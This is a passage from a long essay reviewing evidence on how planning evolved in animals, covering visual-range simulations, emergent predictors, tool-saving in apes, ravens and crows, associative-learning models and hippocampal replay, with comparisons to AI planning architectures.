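Most of the gain in visual range comes from seeing through air instead of water. Lifting the smaller eye out of the water multiplies its range by about 30, and enlarging it then triples that range. If an animal can see 100 times as far in every direction, the volume it can watch grows by a factor of 100³, or one million, the figure given in *Neuroscience needs evolution*. The gain from air remained large when the researchers varied the light from full daylight to starlight and the water from clear to murky.

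If a predator approaches at five metres per second, an animal has 1.2 seconds before it arrives from six metres away and two minutes before it arrives from 600 metres away. On land, plants and hills often block the view, and MacIver's group made these obstacles part of the hypothesis. An animal with only one sensible escape route has nothing to plan, even if it has plenty of time. Obstacles create several routes, and the best one depends on what the predator does.

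### A simulated prey animal

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a prey animal that must cross a 15 × 15 grid to reach safety, at least 14 moves away. The predator starts at a random position and is on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It chases the prey 75% of the time and otherwise moves mostly at random.

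One version of the prey plans by Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo does, with a new search before every move. If the predator is out of sight, the prey uses the last sighting and how predators move to work out where the predator could be, then starts each simulation from one of these positions. The search ends after a set number of simulated states: 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000.

With four moves available at each step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, so even a search of 5,000 states can thoroughly cover only about six moves ahead.

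Another version of the prey acts from habit. It picks one of the routes by which the 5,000-state planner had reached safety and follows it to the end, whatever the predator does. Each time a route succeeds, the prey becomes more likely to choose it again. Mugan and MacIver used the planner's routes so that the two versions would start with equally good knowledge.

On an open grid representing open water, the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. When the prey simulated 100 states per move, seeing further made no clear difference to survival. When they simulated 1,000 or 5,000 states, prey that could see further survived more often, so sight and planning each made the other more useful. But prey that acted from habit did about as well as the best planner at every visual range. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edge of the grid, and an animal can simply remember such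 a route.

For land, the researchers generated 200 grids with obstacles that blocked both animals' view, and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. They set the amount of clutter by its entropy, *H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of squares with an obstacle. The second column below gives the corresponding shares.

| Clutter | Squares blocked | Benefit of deeper planning | Habit compared with the 5,000-state planner |
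|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*H* = 0 to 0.3) | 0–5% | smaller | no significant difference |
| Medium (*H* = 0.4 to 0.6) | 8–15% | largest | survived significantly less often |
| High (*H* = 0.7 to 0.9) | 19–32% | smaller | no significant difference |

The planning prey's survival rate also peaked at medium clutter, where the best route depended on the predator's movements. In nearly open or very crowded grids, the successful routes were again much alike. The planning prey hid behind obstacles, stepped back and forth to stay out of sight, and lured the predator the wrong way, without being programmed to use these tactics.

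The prey still needed to see far for planning to give it an advantage. When the researchers limited its view to at most five squares in the grids with the most varied routes, the prey stopped hiding. The planner then did no better than a habit-based animal with an unrestricted view.

Mugan and MacIver tested a prey animal that planned only when it entered or crossed a well-connected area, where many squares are within easy reach, and followed habit elsewhere. In the more complex grids, its survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned before every move.

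To relate the grids to real habitats, they compared lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly gaps are distributed. The planner had a significant advantage on grids that resembled land, but not on those that resembled coastal waters or coral reefs. It did best on grids that resembled savanna, with patches of open ground and cover. This classification is rough because the ranges for the three habitats overlap. Some grids were counted under more than one habitat, so the 200 grids produced 251 entries. Of these, 139 were for land and only 42 for reefs and similar habitats, which made a real advantage easier to detect on land.

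### What the simulation assumes

Mugan and MacIver wrote the planner in this simulation themselves, and nothing in the simulation evolves. They gave the planner a correct map and an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves. The results indicate where natural selection would favour animals that already had some ability to plan, but not how that ability could arise. An animal with a poor model of its predators might benefit much less from planning.

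The simulation also tests only part of the hypothesis. Seeing further gives an animal more information and more time, but the simulated prey can examine up to 5,000 states before each move however close the predator is, so all the benefit of seeing further comes from information. Thinking also uses none of the prey's energy.

The habit-based prey is a weak baseline for comparison with planning. It ignores the predator once it has set off, whereas a policy could respond to the predator's current position. With 225 squares, there are at most 225² = 50,625 combinations of prey and predator positions, so even a table could store a response to each. Deeper planning did beat shallower planning on the same grids, which is good evidence that looking ahead helps there. But the simulation doesn't show whether a well-trained policy that reacts to the predator could do as well without planning.

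### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

Natural selection rewards accurate predictions only when they help an organism survive and reproduce. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) tested whether a dynamics model could emerge under similar conditions.

Their agent has two networks: a policy, and a second network that takes an observation and an action and produces a substitute for the next observation. At each step, the policy receives the real observation with probability *p* and the substitute otherwise, and nothing in its input marks which one it received. Until another real observation arrives, the second network also takes its own output as its next input observation.

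The researchers trained both networks to increase the agent's total reward and never scored the accuracy of the substitutes. They used a population-based search related to evolution strategies, which tests many slightly different versions of the agent on the task and uses the results to decide how to change the weights.

In one task, the agent moves a cart to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. It succeeded when it saw 10% of the real observations, and about half the time when it saw 5%. To test what the second network had learned, the researchers trained new policies entirely in the environment it simulated, then ran them on the real task. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. This worked best with models from agents that had seen about 3–5% of the real observations. Agents that could look more often didn't develop a model, since they didn't need one.

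These models predicted accurately only where it helped with the task. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a perfect predictor would learn that when the agent moves right, everything in view shifts left. A typical model learned the corresponding shift only for moves down and to the right, which was enough to do the task. In a car-racing task, the model learned to predict upcoming bends, though it sometimes predicted one that wasn't there.

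Architecture mattered here, as it did in Sokoban. In the grid world, a convolutional model with 1,201 adjustable parameters reliably outperformed a fully connected model with 10,650. The researchers could not interpret the fully connected model's predictions.

An agent can also succeed with a badly wrong model. For the easier task of keeping an upright pole balanced, Freeman and colleagues chose the pole's dynamics at random and worked out a controller for this imaginary pole. For a wide range of these choices, the resulting controller also balanced the real pole. This is consistent with the theorem about generally capable agents, because this agent had only one goal.

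The experiment suggests that natural selection could produce a dynamics model when animals have to act on things they can't currently see, as a prey animal does when its predator has gone behind a bush. But the agents did not plan. Their model filled in what was probably happening as a result of the action just taken, and the policy never used it to compare alternative actions. The design also included the loop that fed each prediction back as the next input, so training only had to determine what the model predicted. That loop makes the whole agent recurrent, even in the grid world, where both networks were stateless.

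Freeman and colleagues mention two related experiments. Risi and Stanley (2019) evolved a world model and a policy together, and Marques and colleagues (2007) altered the sensor information available to evolving controllers for racing cars. Both concern the evolution of prediction, which is only part of planning. The Sokoban networks come closer to planning as a whole, but they learned through ordinary training instead of evolution. A more direct test would start with a population that had neither a dynamics model nor a search procedure, and vary how far its members could see and how much cover they had.

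### Animals that do not fit the pattern

If seeing farther on land led to planning, amphibians should show some sign of it. Osvath and Johansson (2024), in *A short natural history of mental time travels*, accept that land made planning more useful but doubt that the earliest land vertebrates had evolved it. Amphibian brains still resemble those of lobe-finned fish in several ways and still have the Mauthner neurons, which trigger very fast escapes. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* likewise finds that the basic forebrain architecture for approaching and avoiding things apparently survived the move to land.

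Osvath and Johansson give more weight to warm-bloodedness. Birds and mammals have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size and use about 20 times as much energy. They need far more food and can travel much further to find it, so it is worthwhile for them to compare possible trips in advance. Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that there is less evidence of planning in reptiles, even though many live on land and see well. They suggest that brain size and the speed of neural computation may also limit planning, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps.

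Some aquatic animals also seem to do more than react. Fish can take shortcuts and new routes to a goal, and groupers hunt cooperatively with moray eels. Mugan and MacIver regard such hunting as a rare exception and note that mental maps have uses besides planning. They also note that octopuses and their relatives, like jumping spiders on land, have unusually sharp sight for invertebrates, and that whales and dolphins can sense distant objects by echolocation. These cases suggest that detailed long-range sensing matters more than land itself. The same cases make the hypothesis harder to test, unless researchers decide in advance how far and how sharply an animal must sense.

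Barbara Finlay, an evolutionary neuroscientist at Cornell University, told Quanta Magazine that she doubts planning arose only with vision, and gave the example of salmon, which use smell when they migrate. Mugan and MacIver themselves think planning probably began with stationary targets, such as an insect nest that an animal could find again by smell. On this view, long-range vision later favoured a form of planning that could keep up with moving predators and prey.

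The fossils can't settle these questions. Eyes seldom fossilise, so researchers usually reconstruct their size from the socket and the ring of small bones around the eye, as The Conversation's *The eyes have it* explains. They then infer visual range from eye size, and behaviour from visual range. Larger eyes would also help an animal that snaps at whatever comes close without planning, and MacIver thinks the first land vertebrates hunted this way. The fossils therefore support his account of vision much better than his account of planning, which depends mainly on the simulation and on comparisons between living animals. Birds and mammals evolved many of their mental abilities separately, but both are warm-blooded, so comparing them with other land animals doesn't separate the effects of sight from those of a fast brain that uses a lot of energy.

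MacIver's group has since built an arena called Cellworld, in which mice move among obstacles with a robot present. In an *NIH Biographical Sketch* from Northwestern University (2026), he writes that changing the layout strongly affects the mice's behaviour. He adds that, in ongoing work, predators with simple movements encourage automatic responses, while those with complex movements suppress them. Such experiments can test whether the habitat affects when a mouse plans, but not whether longer sight led its distant ancestors to evolve planning. To test the hypothesis against fossils, his co-author Lars Schmitz has proposed checking whether eye size changed in the same way during other moves between water and land, including those of marine reptiles.

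## Animal behaviour and brains: what counts as evidence of planning

Many experiments test whether an animal will take a tool that it can only use later. Taking the tool does not necessarily show foresight, because in most of these experiments the animal has already used the tool to get food and may simply have learned that it is worth having.

### Apes and ravens that save tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call trained bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose between suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to a waiting room for an hour. To succeed, the ape had to take a suitable tool along and bring it back. Six apes had 16 attempts each, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. They succeeded seven times on average, with individual scores from 2 to 15.

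The two best apes repeated the test with a 14-hour overnight delay. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that Dokana, an orangutan, brought back the right tool in 7 of 11 trials, and Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that Kuno, a bonobo, did so in 8 of 12. In a control test, the researchers rewarded other apes for bringing back the right tool without using it. Most didn't bring it, which Mulcahy and Call took as evidence against a simple association between tool and food.

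Later results with apes were mixed. In *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), three chimpanzees planned when they needed a tool, but none did when they had to save an object to trade with a person. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can make such trades after a delay, but cautions that they may have picked the object only because training had rewarded it heavily.

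In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath ran similar tests on five hand-raised ravens. Wild ravens seldom use tools and don't barter, so an instinct for hiding food would not explain success. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a token for food. Before the first test, they saw the box without having a stone, or met the trader without having a token. An hour later, in another place, they could choose between the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the trader appeared 15 minutes or 17 hours after that.

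| Test | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen object used after 15 minutes | 79% | 78% |
| Chosen object used after 17 hours | 89% | 96% |
| Object chosen over a small food reward, 15-minute delay | 74% | 73% |
| Object chosen over a small food reward, no delay | 100% | 100% |

Kabadayi and Osvath gave two main reasons for calling this planning. The ravens chose the useful object in all eight of their first trials, before they could have formed a habit of saving it. They also chose it more often when there was no delay, whereas an object with a fixed value of its own should be equally attractive with or without a delay.

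The main alternative to planning is that the ravens chose the stone and the token because both had already earned them food in training. Luck is a weaker explanation, since eight correct choices out of eight would happen by chance only once in 4⁸ = 65,536 attempts.

### Lind's model of learned value

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a model that learns two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the value of doing a particular thing in a particular situation. The other, *w*, is the value of being in that situation at all. After each action, the model updates both:

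Δ*v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, *w*′ is its learned value, and *α* sets the speed of learning.

Lind used *α* = 0.2 and gave the good food a value of 6. If we ignore the small penalty he attached to each action, the learned value of the box rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time a raven uses the stone and gets food. The next time the raven picks up the stone and comes to the box, the stone's value rises from 0 to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With more training, the value of the food spreads back to the stone, and picking it up becomes worthwhile in itself.

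The model chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*ᵛ. Suppose picking up the stone has reached a value of 6, taking the small food reward is worth 2, and taking any of three useless objects is worth 0. The model then picks the stone about 97% of the time. Without *w*, the stone never gains value, because no food follows directly from picking it up, and the model takes the small reward 65% of the time. Lind's simulations showed the same contrast, so learning with *w* could explain the results but simple stimulus–response learning could not.

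The full model reproduced the main pattern in both studies. It also did better on the raven tests than on the ape tests, just as the real ravens did better than the real apes. Lind attributes this to the ravens having more training and a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. The long delays added little difficulty, since an animal doesn't forget overnight what a token is worth. The perfect scores without a delay came in the last of the four tests, when every correct choice led straight to food.

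Lind's model underestimated the ravens' success with the stone, perhaps because these birds had handled many objects before. The apes in Mulcahy and Call's control test brought back the tool in 2 of 16 trials, less often than the model predicted. Lind suggests that the long gap between taking the tool and getting the reward weakened the association, but he considers the result hard to interpret.

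One of Lind's supporting arguments is that associative learning has already beaten people at Go and chess. This argument is weaker than it looks because AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the programs he cites, also search through future positions.

Lind concludes only that associative learning could explain the results of both studies. His simulated animals have no dynamics model, and they save tools for the same reason that Garfinkel's chess program protects its queen. Whether the ravens planned is therefore the same question as whether a trained network plans, and in both cases we can't tell from success on tasks similar to those in training.

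Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), replying to earlier critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, define planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no inborn advantage. Lind points out that his model meets this definition, but the model has no rollouts, so it doesn't plan even in the loose sense. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, also denies that the experiments demonstrate planning in ravens. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* treats the raven results as unsettled but argues that association can't explain everything birds do, since chicks can find their way around a barrier without any earlier experience. The chicks' behaviour is evidence for a mechanism other than association, but that mechanism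 need not be planning.

### Choosing between tools that have all worked

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed a test in which every tool on offer had earned food before, so a crow couldn't succeed by picking the most valuable one. Their team included researchers who had published opposing interpretations of earlier studies.

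The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then practised a sequence with the tube. They saw the baited tube for one minute, chose from a tray of objects in another compartment five minutes later, and could return to the tube after ten more minutes. In the test, the researchers showed them the platform or the dispenser instead. The tray held all three tools, a ball and a piece of apple, which the crows liked less than the meat in the apparatus.

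Four crows reached the test. Three chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth in 3, where guessing would average 2. The birds ignored the ball and the apple throughout, but the top three birds' results remain statistically significant even if only the three tools count as options.

These results rule out a fixed ranking of the tools, which would have favoured the stick, but not a policy that takes the last apparatus the bird saw as an input. Each crow had practised using the stone with the platform, so it could have learned to choose the stone after seeing the platform. Following that rule requires a memory lasting five minutes, but the crow doesn't need to imagine going back. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is an unlikely explanation but can't exclude it completely. They propose a control in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the apparatus.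 A crow that expects the apparatus to be gone later should then take the apple.

### Separating habit from expectation

Psychologists use a similar idea to test whether rats act from habit. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then remove the lever and make the rat ill after it eats the pellets, so that it stops wanting them. When they return the lever, they deliver no pellets, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

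A rat that presses a lever because it expects pellets should press less as soon as the pellets lose their value. After moderate training, rats usually do, but after long training they often keep pressing as before. Lind's model would also keep pressing, because the stored value of pressing changes only when the model presses again. He therefore recommends testing without rewards. The apes and ravens were still earning food during their tests, so they were still learning.

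A rat that passes this test chooses its action for the expected effect, which is part of agency. But it needs to predict only one step, from lever to pellet. It could even use a stored list of the outcomes that each action eventually leads to. Such a list would help when an outcome loses its value, but not when a door on the way to it closes. To show that a rat can combine predictions about successive steps, researchers have to change the route to the reward rather than the reward's value.

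### Orangutans and jumping spiders

Adult male orangutans with large cheek pads give loud calls that carry more than a kilometre. In *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013) compared the direction of these calls with where the animals went afterwards, using records of 1,169 calls by 15 males in a Sumatran swamp forest. One dominant male made more than half of the calls.

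If the calls were unrelated to later travel, the direction of a call and the direction of travel would differ by about 90° on average. An hour after a male's first spontaneous call of the day, the median difference was 45°. Calls given in the evening, near the sleeping nest, predicted the next day's direction. At noon the next day, the difference was at most 53° on half of the 36 days with data, compared with the 29% of days expected by chance.

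The males therefore seem to remember a direction or destination overnight, and no experimenter had trained them to do so. But a male following a familiar circuit could produce the same pattern without comparing possible trips. The calls are evidence that he retains information overnight, but much weaker evidence about how he chose the direction.

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, choose routes over a much shorter time. In experiments by Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson in the 1990s, a spider could see its prey from a platform but had to climb down and lose sight of it before taking one of two routes. Only one route led to the prey, and the spiders usually took it, even when it first led them away.

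*Portia* scans the scene before setting out. Later work by Tarsitano and Richard Andrew suggested that it follows the connected parts of a route with its eyes and loses interest in routes with gaps. This would be a kind of search, similar to tracing a star graph back from the target. But the spider can search by looking along the objects in front of it, so it may need to remember only which way to start.

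### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

Researchers can look directly for brain activity that represents possible futures. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each active mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers can estimate where a rat is by recording many of these cells at once. When the rat stands still, the cells sometimes become active in sequence, as if the rat were running along a path.

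Rats often pause at a fork in a maze and look down each path in turn, a behaviour psychologists call vicarious trial and error. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that, during these pauses, place cells in the hippocampus fired in sequences that represented positions ahead of the rat, first along one arm of the maze and then along the other. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (2026) treats such sequences as simulations of possible routes, comparable to the lines of play in Monte Carlo tree search.

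*Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks* describes an experiment by Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster with about 250 of these cells. In an open two-metre square, rats alternately found food at a known home location and at one of 36 possible places. Pfeiffer and Foster found that before a rat set off for home, the cells' activity often traced the path it was about to take. Because the other food location kept changing, many of these paths joined a start and a goal that the rat had not linked before.

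Anoopum Gupta and colleagues reported in 2010 that the sequences can also follow shortcuts a rat has never taken, joining sections it knows from separate trips. This is the best sign in these studies that an animal's brain contains something composable, since a recording of past journeys would not include the shortcut.

However, the sequences don't always serve the next decision. Some run backwards from a reward, which could spread its value to places earlier on the route. In Lind's model, value moves back along a route only as the animal repeats it, but backward replay could do this while the animal rests. The animal would then be training a policy in advance, as the Dreamer systems do with their rollouts, instead of planning when it chooses.

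Evidence from people suggests that replay supports both planning and memory preservation. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found more replay of possible paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After people learned the result, replay favoured paths they had visited less often recently, which looks more like preserving memories. In rats, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that replay mostly concerned past experience and did not predict the next choice.

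To show that an animal uses the sequences, researchers have to interfere with them. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which most replay occurs, and the rats became worse at choices that depended on where they had just been. But this removed every replayed path at once. The interventions in Sokoban networks were more precise because they redirected a single planned route.

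### A network that learns when to pause

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) presents an artificial agent that can either act or stop to imagine a sequence of actions. A recurrent network that models the prefrontal cortex controls this choice. The imagined actions come from the agent's own policy, so each imagined sequence, or rollout, shows the agent what it would probably do next and where that would lead.

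Imagining takes time that the agent could spend moving, so it helps only when it improves the next actions enough to make up for the delay. In a navigation task, the agent learned to plan in those cases. Jensen and colleagues use this to explain why people think for longer before some moves than others, and they report that the agent's rollouts resemble replay in rodents.

The agent plans in the strict sense, since a rollout can improve its choice without new experience of the maze. But Jensen and colleagues gave it the ability to run rollouts, so training only had to teach it when to use them and how to respond to the results. The Sokoban network that paced in circles had to learn the ability to look ahead as well as how to use it.

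*REMI* (2025) connects a planning network to a recurrent network that has already learned to track position. The recurrent network uses units that behave like grid cells, which are active at regularly spaced locations. The planning network learns to move this internal position towards a target while the simulated animal stays still, and researchers can read the intermediate locations from the activity. When the model also includes a hippocampus, it can reconstruct what the animal would sense along the way. The training directly rewards getting closer to the target, so the model shows how such a circuit could work, but not how an animal would come to have one.

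Animal brains are also recurrent. A rat that compares two arms of a maze has to keep some result from the first while it considers the second. No known animal plans with a stateless network, so animals offer no example of the planning Kokotajlo expected from larger feedforward networks. This doesn't prove that recurrence is necessary, because all animal brains are recurrent, including those of animals that show no sign of planning.

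### The order in which abilities appeared

In *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, Bennett (2021) proposes 13 hypotheses about the human lineage over the past 600 million years. To decide whether the early members of a group had an ability, he checks whether varied living members have it and share the brain mechanisms behind it, whether older branches lack it or produce it differently, and whether it would have been useful to those early animals.

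His first hypothesis is that steering towards food and away from danger evolved in early bilaterians, the ancestors of nearly all animals with a left and a right side. Living worms steer this way, while sea anemones, which belong to an older branch, mostly wait for food to reach them. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* will cross a barrier of unpleasant copper if the food beyond it smells strong enough. A smell that attracts the worm when it is hungry often has no effect when it is full. A worm can therefore keep an internal state and weigh conflicting signals without simulating anything.

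Bennett places associative learning in early bilaterians too. His later book *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023) attributes trial-and-error learning of the kind used in AI to early vertebrates, the simulation of possible actions to early mammals, and the ability to anticipate future needs to early primates. On this account, animals learned policies for hundreds of millions of years before any of our ancestors planned. The sequence covers only the human line, so it doesn't conflict with planning in ravens, whose ancestors could have evolved it separately. But the later steps rely on behavioural studies, in which it is hard to tell a planner from a well-trained policy.

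Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist place the main divide much later in evolution, between humans and all other animals. In *Memory for stimulus sequences* (2017), they collected 108 experiments in which 14 species of birds and mammals had to tell sequences of signals apart. The animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, sometimes even after thousands of trials, while people learn such tasks within tens of trials. The researchers propose that other animals remember a sequence as a set of fading traces, without an exact record of the order. In a 2023 study by Lind and colleagues, bonobos also failed to learn the order of two signals in more than 2,000 trials.

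Poor memory for order would make it hard to learn a long procedure by watching it, or to hold several plans in mind and compare them. It could still be compatible with the ordered paths in the rat hippocampus, because a rat doesn't have to remember a whole sequence to produce one. If it knows which places can be reached from each place, it can generate a route one step at a time. It couldn't work out a sequence of coloured lights this way, because nothing about a red light indicates whether green comes next.

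## What evolution would minimally need, and what follows for AI design

Natural selection can't build a planner in anticipation of its use. Each part has to help an animal survive and reproduce soon after it appears, or at least do very little harm. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls this hill-climbing, in which evolution keeps whatever is an improvement at the time.

*Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's division of creatures into four kinds. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test actions internally and discard the bad ones without trying them, which is planning in the loose sense. Gregorian creatures also use language and other social tools to benefit from what others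 have discovered. Dennett admits that he said too little about how a Skinnerian creature could evolve into a Popperian one.

### Eight candidate requirements

Some ideas about what this change would take come from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024) traces a series of increasingly complex control systems from early vertebrates to humans. Other requirements are inferences from the experiments and from arguments about planning in general.

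| Requirement | Possible use before planning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the animal must act | Better-aimed reactions | MacIver |
| A habitat where fixed reactions fail | Makes learning worthwhile | MacIver, Tomasello |
| A predictor of what an action does next | Control of fast movements | LeCun, for planning; its use in movement is an inference |
| Running the predictor without the senses | Keeping track of hidden prey | Inference from Freeman and colleagues' experiment |
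| Memory for the imagined sequence | Keeping track of hidden prey | Tomasello; the minimum amount is an inference |
| A way to value where the sequence ends | Choosing between real situations | Dennett |
| Holding back the first impulse | Freezing when a predator is near | Tomasello |
| A benefit above the cost in energy and delay | None, since this is a condition and not an ability | Inference from natural selection |

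An animal needs time to plan, but it does not have to plan when a predator appears. It could compare escape routes while it rests and store the results as habits. Long-range sight is therefore one way to gain time, not a requirement. The simulation by MacIver's group did not test his argument about time.

Planning would still be possible in a habitat where fixed reactions work well, but natural selection would not favour it. Tomasello gives breathing and swallowing as human responses that can stay automatic because the stimuli are predictable. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, makes a more general argument. Suppose an animal can store 1,000 responses, each of which works in ten similar situations, for a total of 10,000. That might be enough for life in a pond, but it would be only 1% of the situations in a habitat that has a million. Ruthenis argues that if most situations are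 too different from those the stored responses cover, the animal has to model the situation it is in. This assumes that no compact rule covers the habitat, and Chapman found the same weakness in Ginsberg's counting argument. Ruthenis also says that his argument shows a need for a model of the world but not for a search through possible actions.

Planning requires a predictor, because simulating the future means predicting it. But a predictor could be useful long before planning evolves. Suppose an animal's muscles respond to what it sees after a tenth of a second. A paw striking at two metres per second travels 20 centimetres in that time, so an animal that relies only on its eyes will correct a position the paw has already left. If it can predict where the paw is now, it will strike more accurately, even without planning.

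Simpler kinds of prediction are very common in animals. Godfrey-Smith reports that most groups of animals with a left and a right side can learn by classical conditioning, as when a dog learns that food follows a bell. Even the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, can learn this way. But this isn't yet a dynamics model, because the dog learns what follows the bell, not what would follow each of its own possible actions.

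Running the predictor independently of the senses is the hardest step to explain. Like Freeman and colleagues' agents, an animal that tracks hidden prey predicts only the results of the actions it is taking. A planner has to predict the results of actions it isn't taking, without moving its muscles or mistaking the prediction for the present situation.

Imagined practice might bridge this gap. An animal at rest could run through actions it might have taken and adjust its habits, as rats may do during replay. But nobody has shown that such practice evolved before planning.

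Planning also requires memory, but very little. If an animal imagines one sequence of actions at a time and replans after every move, it has to remember four things: the state it is now imagining, the first action of the current sequence, the best outcome found so far, and the first action that led to that outcome. When a sequence ends better than the previous best, the animal updates the last two items. It can forget the rest of the sequence, so poor memory for the order of events would not rule out this kind of planning.

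The animal also needs a way to rank the outcomes it imagines. Dennett suggests that early Popperian creatures ranked their options by the feelings they aroused, as if some of them smelled bad. He cites the Garcia effect, in which a rat that falls ill after eating avoids the taste of that food, often after a single experience. He calls this a crude substitute for a model with more understanding, because misleading smells can easily trick the rat. His suggestion explains where the values could come from, but not how the animal simulates outcomes. Lind's model also ranks actions by learned value, without predicting future states.

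If an animal acts on its first impulse, any simulation finishes too late to help. Tomasello thinks the earliest vertebrates could only freeze, which stops all action at once, whereas mammals can suppress one option in favour of another. He sees a similar change in human infants. When a toy is behind a transparent barrier, infants up to 11 months old tend to reach straight for it and hit the barrier. But an animal can plan while moving. The Sokoban network gained time by walking in circles, and an animal could choose its next turn while walking along a path.

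Finally, the benefits of planning have to outweigh the delay it causes and the energy it uses. Suppose the first second of thought raises an animal's chance of success by 6 percentage points, the next by 3 and the third by 1.5, while each second of delay lowers it by 2. The animal does best to think for two seconds, for a net gain of 5 points. If only one decision in a hundred benefits like this, the average gain is 0.05 points per decision, yet the animal has to feed the extra brain tissue all the time. Planning is therefore more likely to evolve if it can use tissue that the animal already needs for something else.

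### Four accounts of the path

In Tomasello's account, the first vertebrates could only decide whether to go ahead with an action. Planning began with the first mammals, which could simulate two possible actions and choose between them. The first great apes could also reconsider a decision when they learned something new. The evidence comes from experiments with living lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees, which stand in for these ancestors. Bennett proposes a similar order.

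Not everyone accepts such clear stages. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* also divides agency into levels but finds no reason to start them with reptiles, because many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* gives a more gradual account, in which control began with simple feedback loops and animals gained new kinds of control as they moved onto land, became active at night and climbed into trees. Several control systems end up working in parallel, so a planner might be one more system alongside the older ones instead of a level above them.

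Dennett's sequence raises the question of whether animals must have the simpler abilities before they can plan. In a 2013 survey of invertebrate learning that Godfrey-Smith uses, every animal that learned by trial and error could also be classically conditioned, but many that could be conditioned showed no trial-and-error learning, which fits a fixed order. However, the survey lists no trial-and-error learning in spiders, and the spider *Portia* seems to compare routes before it sets out. If spiders lacked such learning, *Portia* would be a Popperian creature that had skipped the Skinnerian stage. Godfrey-Smith warns, though, that a missing report may only mean that researchers didn't run the right experiment.

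Ruthenis gives the most detailed account of how the parts could combine. His example is a network that plays platform games. At first it has fixed responses, such as jumping over a projectile. If the height of a jump varies between levels, the network learns to test it and adjust. In some levels, jumping might also fire a shot, which is dangerous near objects the player mustn't break. When there are too many such combinations to memorise, the network has to experiment and keep what works.

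Because experiments can be fatal, the network then benefits from practising on an internal model of a typical level. Once it can fit the model to its current level, it can use the model to plan. Planning leads the network into unfamiliar situations where its old responses fail, which makes planning even more valuable.

This account puts imagined practice before planning, so it offers a use for the detached predictor before planning exists, when one is most needed. But Ruthenis calls the account highly speculative and expects the details to be wrong. Planning also may not keep gaining influence as he describes, because an animal can turn a plan that works repeatedly into a habit. Rats do seem to shift towards habit after long training.

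Elias Schmied denies that humans took such a path. He thinks human planning is a collection of separate habits that people learn from one another, with no general procedure underneath. His main argument is that the reward for a plan can come long after the decision. If you order a cake for next week, it is hard to see how your brain could credit the right action when the cake arrives. Social approval comes much sooner, and he thinks people copy behaviour that makes them look sensible or successful. Over thousands of years, in his view, cultural selection has favoured habits that also achieve long-term goals.

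Delay is a serious problem for learning from rewards alone, but a composable model avoids it. Someone can learn on separate occasions that shops take orders and that they deliver what people have ordered, then combine the two predictions without ever having ordered a cake. People learn most facts about shops from other people, as Schmied could reply, but that doesn't explain how someone combines those facts in a new situation.

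Evidence from other animals also counts against the strongest version of Schmied's claim. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* argues that because living great apes plan for future goals, their common ancestor with humans probably pursued goals individually before humans evolved shared ones. The experiments on planning in apes had mixed results, but shortcuts in rat replay are also hard to explain by culture. Schmied accepts that people have general abilities for navigating their immediate surroundings. His account is more plausible for plans that cover months or years.

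Culture could also have improved an existing ability to plan. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that a brain can represent goals and the transitions between states without being aware of it. It suggests that as our ancestors learned to interpret other people's minds, they became more aware of these processes in themselves. People could then have taught one another to plan better.

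### Building in a model or adding recurrence

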